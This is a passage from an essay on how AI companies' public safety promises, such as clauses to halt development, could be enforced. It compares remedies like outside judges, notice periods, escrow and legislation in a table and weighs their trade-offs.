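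Karnofsky's argument shows that somebody should be able to change a promise, but not that it should be the company. Suppose that halting is the right decision in eight out of ten cases that trigger a clause. A rule that always requires halting would be right eight times, and a company that always finds a reason to continue would be right twice. An outside panel with good evidence might be right nine times.

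Another objection is that companies will promise less if they know that somebody will enforce their promises. In the first example in this section, the company gained $2 billion from a promise with an expected cost of $1 billion. If the chance of having to stop rose from 5% to 15%, the expected cost would be $3 billion, and the company would sign only a promise it could escape. Strict enforcement may therefore leave the public with fewer promises, especially from companies close to the trigger.

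That loss may be small, because companies already promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a clear policy to halt development when their safeguards were inadequate. Four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. One of the four was xAI, which had written only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. If a company refused to sign an enforceable version of its promise, that would also give the public a reason to doubt the original.

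### Correcting a promise without escaping it

The remedies differ in how well they distinguish a company that has found a mistake from one that has found the promise inconvenient.

| Remedy | Can the company correct a mistake? | How could it escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to enforce | If the trustee agrees | By winning over the trustee |
| Outside judge | Yes, if the judge may consider new facts | By choosing the judge or withholding evidence |
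| Notice period | Yes, after a delay | By acting long before the trigger |
| One-way changes | Only if the promise was too weak | By abandoning the whole policy |
| Escrow | No | By paying, if the gain is large enough |
| Mutual promise | If the other parties agree | By agreement, or by cheating in secret |
| Law | If the legislature acts | By lobbying |

A notice period and an outside judge are the best combination. The notice period deals with mistakes the company finds early, before it knows whether a change will help or hurt it, and the judge deals with those nobody notices until the promise is triggered. Escrow and a trustee's right to sue make both harder to ignore but cannot correct a bad promise.

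One-way changes suit procedures better than thresholds, which need more flexibility because they depend on science that is still developing. A company could promise never to shorten its notice period or take back the power to appoint the judges, because new evidence about AI is unlikely to make either a good idea.
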